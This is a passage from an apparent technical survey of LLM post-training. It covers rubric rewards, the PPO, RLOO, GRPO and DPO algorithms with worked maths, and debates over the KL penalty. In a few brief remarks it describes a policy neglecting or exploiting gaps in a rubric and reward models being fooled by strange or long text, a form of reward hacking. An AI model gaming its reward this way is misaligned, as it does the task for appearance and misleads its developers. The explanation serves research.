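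A fixed rubric can also stop being useful as the policy improves. Once every sampled response meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and no longer separates good responses from bad ones. *RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) replaces criteria only when this happens. A language model compares the current responses and writes a new criterion about a difference that the rest of the rubric doesn't cover. The judge then rescores the same responses. For instance, if every script for a short film now includes the requested characters, the new criterion might take off points when one scene contradicts another.

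Tian and colleagues tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter policy to write video scripts. With fixed rubrics written for each request, its scripts scored 71.98 out of 100, and replacing the worn-out criteria raised this to 75.80. The best replacements described flaws to avoid, while those describing qualities to aim for reached only 73.96. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and also scored the final scripts, which could have favoured the method, but people who compared scripts blind also preferred the results.

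Revising a rubric during training doesn't guarantee better results. Tian and colleagues adapted two older methods that do this, and both did worse than the matching fixed rubrics. They think these methods can discard criteria that still distinguish between responses.

Motwani and colleagues start training with one criterion and add another every 100 steps, always giving half the weight to the newest. A frozen copy of the starting model judges the policy's responses in pairs, and a response's reward on each criterion is the share of the other responses that it beats. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

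Some automatic tests show how much the gradual schedule contributed, which the human test doesn't. On short fiction, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, a policy trained on a fixed rubric with single scores beat the starting model 57.5% of the time. Judging responses in pairs raised this to 69.6%, and adding the schedule raised it to 73.9%. The schedule with single scores gave only 55.7%. The schedule mattered more on health questions, where it raised the improvement over the starting model from 8.3% to 13.4% with single scores. Pairwise judging then added only about one point. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment, are easier to score one response at a time.

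These two experiments give little support for writing a separate rubric for every prompt. On health questions, rubrics written for each question gave a 13.5% improvement, while 13 general criteria gave 14.6% when introduced gradually and judged in pairs. On video scripts, fixed rubrics shared by all requests of one type scored 0.83 points higher than fixed rubrics for individual requests. Separate rubrics may still be worthwhile where prompts contain many specific requirements, as in IFEval.

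### Cost, control and gaps in the rules

Code takes almost no compute to run. Constitutional AI uses a language model to write examples and label comparisons, but an ordinary reward model scores responses during training. Rule-Based Rewards and rubrics need a language model to grade responses throughout training. Rao and Callison-Burch used expert rubrics for research reports with about 14 criteria per question. With one call per criterion, grading eight responses to one prompt takes about 114 calls. Comparing all eight in pairs on 13 criteria, as in the last stage of Motwani and colleagues' method, takes 364 comparisons. Jia and colleagues make fewer comparisons by pairing each response with only one randomly chosen response from the same group.

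These methods still require human work. Constitutional AI relied on human comparisons for helpfulness, and OpenAI needed detailed policies as well as its 518 labels. Jia and colleagues refined their meta-rubric by testing versions of it against about 2,000 human preferences. Without this refinement, the score on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7 to 85.4.

The methods also differ in how easily a developer can change a rule. Adding a principle to Constitutional AI requires relabelling the comparisons and retraining the reward model. With Rule-Based Rewards, the developer rewrites a proposition, checks the grader on the labelled responses and refits the weights, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. Changing the rubric for one prompt is just as easy, but a change to the developer's guidelines may affect thousands of rubrics. In every case, the policy model needs more training before its behaviour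 changes.

More detailed rules give a developer more control over the behaviour they cover, but they leave other behaviour out. A principle about harm applies to every request, but its meaning depends on how the labelling model interprets it. OpenAI's propositions can specify a one-sentence apology, but they give no guidance on a kind of harmful request that the content policy omits. The reward would then come from the helpfulness model, which may score a full answer more highly. When a rubric is the only source of reward, anything it doesn't list earns nothing, so the model being trained can neglect it or even exploit the omission.

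Pairwise rubrics can catch more of these omissions because the judge builds the criteria from the responses. The developer then controls only the general guide, and the judge determines what matters in each case, much as in Constitutional AI. None of these methods settles who should write the rules. Anthropic's researchers thought that a wider group should revise their principles, and Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant parties had already agreed on a policy.

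## Training the model against the reward

Once a developer has a reward, whether from a reward model, written rules or both, the remaining step is to train the policy to produce responses that get higher rewards. Several algorithms do this, and they differ mainly in how they estimate which responses are better than usual and in how much memory they need.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, the policy assigns each possible response y a probability π(y), and the reference model assigns it π_ref(y). Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

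J = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The average is over responses that the policy generates, and β is the reward subtracted per nat of divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models.

The best policy has an exact formula. Because the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref), the objective is also

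J = average of [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Now define a new policy, π*, by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

J = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes J.

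Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 1, A's weight is 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54, so the best policy gives B a probability of 0.54/1.34, or 0.40. At β = 0.5, B's weight rises to 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and its probability to 0.65. At β = 0.1, B's probability exceeds 0.999.

Rewards affect the odds between two responses only through their difference, so it doesn't matter that a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. Their scale does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. Lambert notes that early software adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target, while most current software keeps β fixed.

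The reference model also limits what training can find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but whole responses can be extremely unlikely. At β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ would need a reward about 4.6 points higher than that of a near-certain response to become equally likely.

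Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20 tokens. Direct preference optimisation uses the formula without computing Z, while the algorithms in this section approach π* gradually by sampling responses.

### The policy gradient

To improve the policy, the software needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. It can count the KL penalty as part of each response's reward:

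R(y) = r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The average reward is then the sum of π(y)R(y) over all responses. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities, so the gradient is the sum of R(y)∇π(y), where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the parameters. (R also contains π, but that contribution averages out to zero.) By a standard rule of calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y)∇ln π(y), which gives

gradient = sum of π(y) R(y) ∇ln π(y) = average of R(y) ∇ln π(y)

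Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient of the expected reward from a sample of the policy's own responses, because summing over every possible response is infeasible. The software generates a response, gets its reward, and changes the policy's parameters to make that response more probable in proportion to the reward. The calculation needs only the value of the reward, so the reward can come from a program that counts words or from a neural network.

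Estimates from a few samples are noisy, and subtracting a baseline b from the reward makes them less so. The baseline doesn't change the average, because

average of b∇ln π(y) = b × sum of ∇π(y) = b × ∇(sum of π(y)) = b × ∇1 = 0

In a simple example, a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of writing A instead of B, and the odds are currently even. Raising the parameter increases ln π(A) at a rate of 0.5 and reduces ln π(B) at the same rate. If A's reward is 11 and B's is 10, the estimated gradient is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 when the policy writes A and 10 × −0.5 = −5 when it writes B. The average, 0.25, is positive, which correctly makes A more likely, but single estimates are about twenty times as large, and half of them have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward removes this noise, because the estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for B.

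In practice, baselines remove only part of the noise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) shows that the baseline can depend on the prompt and the text so far without adding bias, as long as it doesn't depend on the token whose probability is changing. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline.

### REINFORCE

The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. In the version for language models, the whole response is one action:

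1. Sample a response y from the policy.
2. Score it and subtract the KL penalty to get R(y).
3. Subtract the baseline b, the average of all rewards so far in training.
4. Change the parameters by α × (R(y) − b) × ∇ln π(y), where α is a small step size.

A single average is a crude baseline when some prompts are harder than others. If the average is 0.5 and every response to a difficult prompt scores between 0.1 and 0.3, training makes all of them less probable, including the best.

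### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) treats each token as a separate action. It adds a value network which, like the critic in Sparrow's training, predicts the reward still to come. This network is another copy of the language model and makes a new prediction at each token.

1. Sample a batch of responses and record the probability the policy gave each token. These are the old probabilities.
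2. Give each token a reward of −β ln(π/π_ref), using that token's probabilities, and add the reward model's score at the last token.
3. Compute each token's advantage A, which is the reward from that token onwards minus the value network's prediction.
4. For each token, divide the new probability by the old one to get the ratio ρ. Change the policy to raise the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).
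5. Train the value network to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
6. Repeat the last two steps, usually up to four times in all, then sample a new batch.

The ratio corrects for training the policy on responses that an older version of it wrote. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token's old probability was 0.10. If the advantage is positive, there is no incentive to raise the probability above 0.12. If the advantage is negative, there is no incentive to lower it below 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the incentive to correct a probability that has moved the wrong way, such as when a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.05.

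On the first pass through a batch, every ratio is exactly 1. According to Lambert, developers often make only one pass when training language models, in which case clipping has no effect and the KL penalty restrains the policy instead.

The advantage in step 3 uses the rewards that followed, which vary a lot from one sample to the next. PPO can rely more on the value network's later predictions instead, which reduces the noise but adds bias when they are wrong. A setting called λ controls the mixture. At λ = 1 PPO uses only the actual rewards, and at λ = 0 it relies on the prediction one token ahead. A common choice for language models is 0.95.

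### RLOO and GRPO

A developer can do without a value network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) works like this:

1. Sample k responses to one prompt.
2. Score each and subtract its KL penalty to get R₁ to Rₖ.
3. Compute the advantage of each response: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average of the other k − 1 rewards.
4. Change the parameters by α × the average of Aᵢ∇ln π(yᵢ).

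Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, combines a similar comparison with PPO's clipping:

1. Sample a group of G responses to one prompt and record the old probabilities.
2. Score each response to get r₁ to r_G, without subtracting the KL penalty.
3. Compute Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation, and give every token in the response this advantage.
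4. Change the policy to raise PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group, minus β times an estimate of the KL divergence.

Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and ignore the KL penalty. For the first response, RLOO's baseline is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, so its advantage is 0.67. For the second, the baseline is 0.67 and the advantage is −0.67. The other two have a baseline of 0.5 and an advantage of 0. In GRPO, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the advantages are 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. (Some software divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which makes the first two 1.22 and −1.22.)

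RLOO leaves out a response's own reward so that the baseline doesn't depend on that response. GRPO's average includes that reward, but Lambert shows that this changes only the scale of the advantages. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantages here would be 0.5 and −0.5, and multiplying them by G/(G − 1), or 4/3, gives RLOO's.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Where the KL penalty enters | Models in memory |
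|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Average of past rewards | Reward for the response | 3: policy, reference model, reward model |
| PPO | Value network's prediction at each token | Reward for each token | 4: the same three and a value network |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | Reward for the response | 3: policy, reference model, reward model |
| GRPO | Group average | Separate term in the loss | 3: policy, reference model, reward model |

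If code computes the reward, the developer needs no reward model, and dropping the KL penalty removes the need for a reference model too. The value network takes up especially large amounts of memory because it is trained alongside the policy, and training a model takes much more memory than running it. RLOO and GRPO save that memory by omitting the value network, but they require generating more responses per prompt.

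### Does preference training need PPO?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that most of PPO's components address a problem that RLHF doesn't have. PPO was designed for systems that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin the policy, whereas an instruction-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each point. The reward model also scores only complete responses, so the value network has no real intermediate rewards to predict.

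The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, with models of about 7 billion parameters. Lowering λ in PPO reduced the reward steadily, and the best setting was λ = 1, with no reliance on later predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly improved performance if it did anything. They then had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with the summaries or preferred replies in the dataset. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won:

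| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE did at least as well as the stripped-down PPO in the fourth row, which still assigns a separate advantage to each token. So treating the whole response as one action did not hurt performance here.

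The results for full PPO are less convincing. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that training went wrong. PPO also lost to DPO by about 10 and 30 points in the two dialogue tests. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites two other studies from 2024 in which carefully tuned PPO beat DPO. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the simpler methods work for preference rewards, but weaker evidence that they beat PPO at its best. Being hard to tune is still a disadvantage, even if experts can get better results from PPO.

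Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges and didn't study over-optimisation. Their argument also depends on the model receiving a single reward at the end. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives the value network intermediate rewards to predict, and they left that case open.

### Corrections to GRPO

GRPO became popular for training models to solve problems with checkable answers, especially after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO's formula.

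The first comes from averaging over each response's tokens. Suppose two bad responses both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short response but only 0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long bad responses less than short ones, and it favours short responses among the good ones. The researchers found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

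Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length and leaves out the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on incorrect responses contributed significantly to the extra length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used Dr. GRPO to repeat its comparison of training on right and wrong answers and found the same pattern, so the correction doesn't overturn every result obtained with GRPO.

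These experiments all used mathematics or similar reasoning problems. The same arithmetic applies to preference and rubric rewards, perhaps more often, because a group of responses with varied scores always contains some below average. With a preference reward, however, responses may also get longer because the reward model gives long ones higher scores, and correcting the formula would not stop that.

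The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the policy answers two questions eight times each, getting one right once and the other right four times. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 for the harder question and 8 for the easier one, compared with 1.75 and 4 without the division. The division therefore makes GRPO give relatively more weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

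This may not be a fault. Lambert points out that one correct answer to a very hard question may be the most useful sample in the batch, and removing the division gives it less weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation with 6,000 prompts in which GRPO made relatively faster progress on the hardest ones, raising the hardest quarter to an average success rate of 99%. Unlike in a real model, learning to answer one prompt could not affect another, because each had its own one-parameter policy.

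The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger for learned rewards. If the four rewards in the earlier example were 0.51, 0.50, 0.505 and 0.505, the advantages would still be 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. A reward model may not reliably distinguish such similar responses, yet GRPO would treat a gap of 0.01 exactly like a gap of 1. Without the division, the nonzero advantages would shrink to 0.005 and −0.005.

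Other successors change the ratio. GRPO computes it for each token, while the reward belongs to the whole response. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio per response:

ρ = (new probability of the response / old probability of the response)^(1/number of tokens)

If four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, their product is 1.08, and its fourth root is about 1.02. With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, GRPO would clip the first token, removing its contribution to the gradient, whereas GSPO would leave the whole response unclipped. A rare token where an argument changes direction can easily have a large ratio, so GRPO may exclude important tokens from the gradient. CISPO instead limits the size of the ratio used to weight each token, so every token still contributes.

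DAPO makes several smaller changes to GRPO. It lets probabilities rise further than they can fall before clipping, drops groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, weights every token in the batch equally, and penalises overlong responses.

Lambert explains that GSPO and CISPO came from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and have especially unstable ratios. Smaller experiments have shown less benefit. Ahmadian and colleagues' clipping results suggest that neither method is much needed for ordinary preference training with short responses and a dense 7-billion-parameter model. Ratios matter more when separate machines generate responses and train the policy at the same time. The policy may then have changed several times since it generated a response, so even the first pass through a batch isn't fully on-policy.

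### Combining several rewards

Sparrow's training added a preference score to a rule score, and OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards fitted a weight for each proposition. In such a sum, the reward that varies more has more influence, whatever its intended importance. Developers often rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, or whiten them (give them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1).

Which response scores highest can depend on whether developers rescale the rewards before or after adding them. Suppose four responses have preference scores of 4, 0, 2 and 2, and rule rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1 because only the first breaks a rule. The totals are 4, 1, 3 and 3, so the response that breaks the rule scores highest. If the developer whitens each reward within the group before adding, the preference scores become 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, and the rule rewards become −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58. The totals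 are then −0.32, −0.84, 0.58 and 0.58, and training favours the third and fourth responses.

Whitening each reward separately also has drawbacks. It magnifies tiny differences in any reward that hardly varies, and it changes the rewards' relative weights from group to group as their spreads change. For example, a rule that a quarter of the responses break carries a heavier penalty per violation than a rule that half of them break.

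Minor rewards can dominate the training signal even when the developer adds all the rewards together first. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every response in a GRPO group is wrong, the accuracy rewards cancel out and any reward for length or format determines the advantages. If one of four wrong answers earns a bonus of 0.05 for being short, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73, larger than the best response had in the earlier example, and the policy learns to give short wrong answers. The paper's solution is to use a single yes-or-no reward where possible, but that isn't an option for a developer who wants an answer that is both pleasant and follows the rules. A gate that withholds the minor bonus from responses that fail the main test would avoid some of this.

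A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable than how much helpfulness to trade for it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 method that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives and balances them with a Lagrange multiplier. In general, this technique uses the reward

R = helpfulness − λ × harm

where λ is now the multiplier, unrelated to PPO's setting. The software raises λ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it, never below zero, when harm is under the limit. Say the limit is 0.02, average harm is 0.05 and the software adjusts λ by ten times the difference. Then λ rises by 0.3, and harmful responses cost more in the next round. The limit applies to the average, however, so a policy can meet it and still give an occasional very harmful response. It also depends on the accuracy of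 the model that measures harm.

Software usually cuts off responses at a maximum length, and a reward model can score unfinished responses unpredictably because its training data contained few of them. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that end with a stop marker and giving the others a fixed penalty.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

By 2025, several groups were training without the KL term. Liu and colleagues defend this for problems with checkable answers. Unlike a reward model trained on the reference model's responses, a program that compares a final answer with the correct one stays reliable however far the policy moves from the reference model. Removing the term also saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four papers that report better performance without the term.

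*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues against removing the KL penalty. It notes that the case for removal often concerns base models without instruction tuning, which may need to change a great deal. In experiments that started from a model that already reasoned well, the penalty made training more stable and kept the policy's responses varied. To let the policy keep improving, the researchers periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Each stage then stays near the previous one, but the policy's total distance from the original model has no fixed limit.

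There are reasons to keep the penalty even when the checker is correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that with β at zero, the objective doesn't involve the original model, which allows catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the training doesn't exercise. The penalty also preserves variety among correct answers. By the formula for π*, if the reference model writes two correct solutions in a ratio of three to one, the best policy under the penalty keeps that ratio. Without the penalty, every policy that is always correct gets the same score, including one that gives the same solution every time.

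The argument for removal doesn't carry over to preference rewards, because a learned model does the scoring and can misjudge strange text, such as Ziegler and colleagues' strings of cheerful words. Rubric rewards fall in between. A language-model grader wasn't trained specifically on the reference model's responses, but it can still misjudge strange text. Only the criteria that code can check are as safe as a mathematics checker.

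A fixed penalty limits improvement as well as damage. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) tries to limit only the damage, on dialogue and code. The reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's responses, and training pulls the policy towards the corrected versions. The pull is weak when a response needs no correction. The policies earned substantially higher rewards and remained stable, even though they moved far from the reference model. The higher rewards are fairly easy to interpret on code, where tests can check the result, but on dialogue they may partly reflect the reward model's mistakes.

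Some of the disagreement may come from faulty software. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still produce the wrong gradient, depending on where the software uses it, and that such errors can make training unstable or even collapse. For example, suppose the software estimates the divergence as ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for each sampled response and adds this to the loss, as GRPO does with its own estimate, instead of including it in the reward. The gradient of that estimate is ∇ln π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The penalty would then, on average, do nothing to move the policy towards the reference model, even though the estimated divergence would be correct on average. In the paper's experiments, models trained with correct gradients did better both on the kind of task used in training and on others. Comparisons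 of training with and without the penalty are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they computed the penalty.

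## Learning directly from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on stored preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived its loss from the same KL-penalised objective that PPO optimises. According to Lambert, an earlier direct method called SLiC-HF was never widely adopted, while DPO brought many more people into post-training research because it needs less computing and is easy to write from scratch.

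### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Under the KL penalty, the best policy π* for a reward r satisfies

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The sum Z is impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, Z cancels:

r(w) − r(l) = β ln(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − β ln(π*(l)/π_ref(l))

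Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with π, the policy being trained, and put this difference into the usual loss for a reward model:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

Here σ is the logistic function. Each log-ratio inside the brackets measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. This log-ratio multiplied by β serves as the response's reward, so the policy is also a reward model.

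This form doesn't restrict which preferences the policy can learn, as long as they fit the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward consistent with that model equals β times a log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt. The constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

Each training step changes the parameters in the direction

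β × P(wrong) × [∇ln π(w) − ∇ln π(l)]

where P(wrong) is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the rejected response winning. The step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and it is larger for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

DPO needs two models in memory, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. *SimPO*, a paper on a DPO variant, points out that a developer could compute the reference model's probabilities beforehand and then remove the model from memory, though standard software doesn't do this. If the stored responses came from a model the developer doesn't have, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model.

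### When both responses become less likely

Before training, both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves the preferred response's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected one's to −1. The difference is 3, so the loss is −ln σ(0.3) = 0.55. The preferred response is now about seven times as likely as it was.

If the log-ratios instead move to −3 and −8, the difference is 5 and the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = 0.47. This is lower than in the first case, although the preferred response has only a twentieth of its original probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, and the rejected response has fallen much further.

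The loss can fall steadily while the preferred responses become less likely, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. This is common in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on held-out test pairs and found that the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses had dropped sharply.

Part of the drop is unavoidable if the reference model wrote the pairs. The average log-ratio over all the responses it would write is

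average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −KL(π_ref, π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average falls below zero as soon as the policy changes. Some pairs can therefore have log-ratios like +2 and −1, which average +0.5, but such pairs can't be typical of the reference model's responses. The preferred responses can still become more likely on average, but only if the log-ratios of the rejected ones fall at least as much as those of the preferred ones rise.

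When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, and the loss does not specify which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* tested this with a single prompt and one-token answers. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" might make it more likely to answer "Yes". A safety dataset that ranks a polite refusal above a rude one also pairs responses with similar meanings.

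*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs an extreme example with three possible responses, where the reference model never gives the third. If the data contains only pairs in which the first is preferred to the second, DPO can minimise its loss with a policy that gives the first 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time. PPO cannot learn this policy, because its KL penalty for the third response would be infinite. Real language models rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero, but DPO still has little control over responses missing from the pairs.

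Likelihood displacement isn't always harmful. The preferred response was only the better of two, and the probability it loses may go to an even better one. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example in which both responses are good, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO's loss treats this pair the same as a pair with one good response and one terrible one, so it can sharply lower the probability of a good response. Lan's alternative uses prior knowledge of the rewards to lower the rejected response's probability less sharply.

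### Four changes to the loss

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO. Four of the best known are IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO.

**Identity preference optimisation (IPO)** is meant to stop DPO from overfitting to labels that look certain. If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite gap between their scores. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the policy makes A more likely relative to B, whatever the value of β. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks certain.

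IPO starts from a different objective. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, it maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so no response can earn an unlimited reward. The resulting loss for a pair is

loss = (log-ratio of w − log-ratio of l − 1/(2β))²

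At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The log-ratios of +2 and −1 have a gap of 3 and a loss of 4. A gap of 8 would have a loss of 9, so training would narrow the gap. But log-ratios of −3 and −8 have a gap of 5 and a loss of zero, so IPO doesn't prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability near its original value.

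The fixed target has other drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO uses the same target for every pair, so it pushes two nearly equal responses as far apart as a good one and a terrible one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the policy can also still favour the rejected response when IPO's loss is zero. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 7 higher than for the preferred one. If the target is 5, reaching it narrows the gap to 2, which leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely.

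**Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO)** removes the need for pairs. Each response has only a label saying whether it was good or bad, such as a thumbs-up from a user. The method takes its name from the psychologists behind prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as their current wealth. According to *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), KTO builds its reference point from the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If z is that reference point and r is a response's log-ratio, then

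loss for a good response = λ₁ × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

loss for a bad response = λ₂ × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

A developer with many more good examples than bad ones can raise λ₂ to compensate, and *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as robust to such imbalance. KTO also addresses displacement more directly than IPO does. If β is 0.1, z is 2 and both weights are 1, a good response has a loss of 0.50 at a log-ratio of +2 and 0.62 at −3, however unlikely any bad response has become. The original paper, *KTO* (2024), reports results as good as or better than those of pair-based methods, and concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

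**Simple preference optimisation (SimPO)** removes the reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

loss = −ln σ(β × [average for w − average for l] − γ)

If the preferred response has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and the rejected one −1.1, then with β = 10 and γ = 0.5 the value inside σ is 10 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the loss is 0.20. The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred response's average should exceed the rejected one's after both are multiplied by β.

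SimPO scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that this makes the training reward match the way the model generates text. DPO scores a response by how much its probability has changed since the start of training, so it can score the preferred response higher while the rejected one remains more likely. Averaging also keeps SimPO from scoring a long response lower merely because it has more tokens. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the method consistently outperformed existing ones without exploiting length. However, its loss has no term that keeps the policy near the model it started from.

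**Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** combines instruction tuning and preference training in one stage, which also makes a reference model unnecessary. It adds a preference term to the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the preferred response:

loss = instruction-tuning loss on w − λ × ln σ(ln[odds(w)/odds(l)])

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If p is 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.3 for the rejected one, the odds are 0.67 and 0.43, and the preference term before weighting is 0.50. The instruction-tuning term counteracts displacement because it rises whenever the preferred response becomes less likely, but it also makes the model imitate that response even when both responses are poor.

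*ORPO* (2024) reports that its method outperformed both instruction tuning and RLHF, and that its lead over DPO grew with model size. These comparisons used scores from a reward model, so they don't show whether people preferred ORPO's outputs.

### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO on film reviews, using GPT-2 Large and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO got the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even beating PPO trained on the true reward. Since the two methods have the same objective, this suggests that PPO was optimising it badly.

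The Reddit summarization experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

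The dialogue test has no proper PPO result because the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the 2.8-billion-parameter base model. They used best-of-128 as a stand-in, and DPO did about as well with far less computation.

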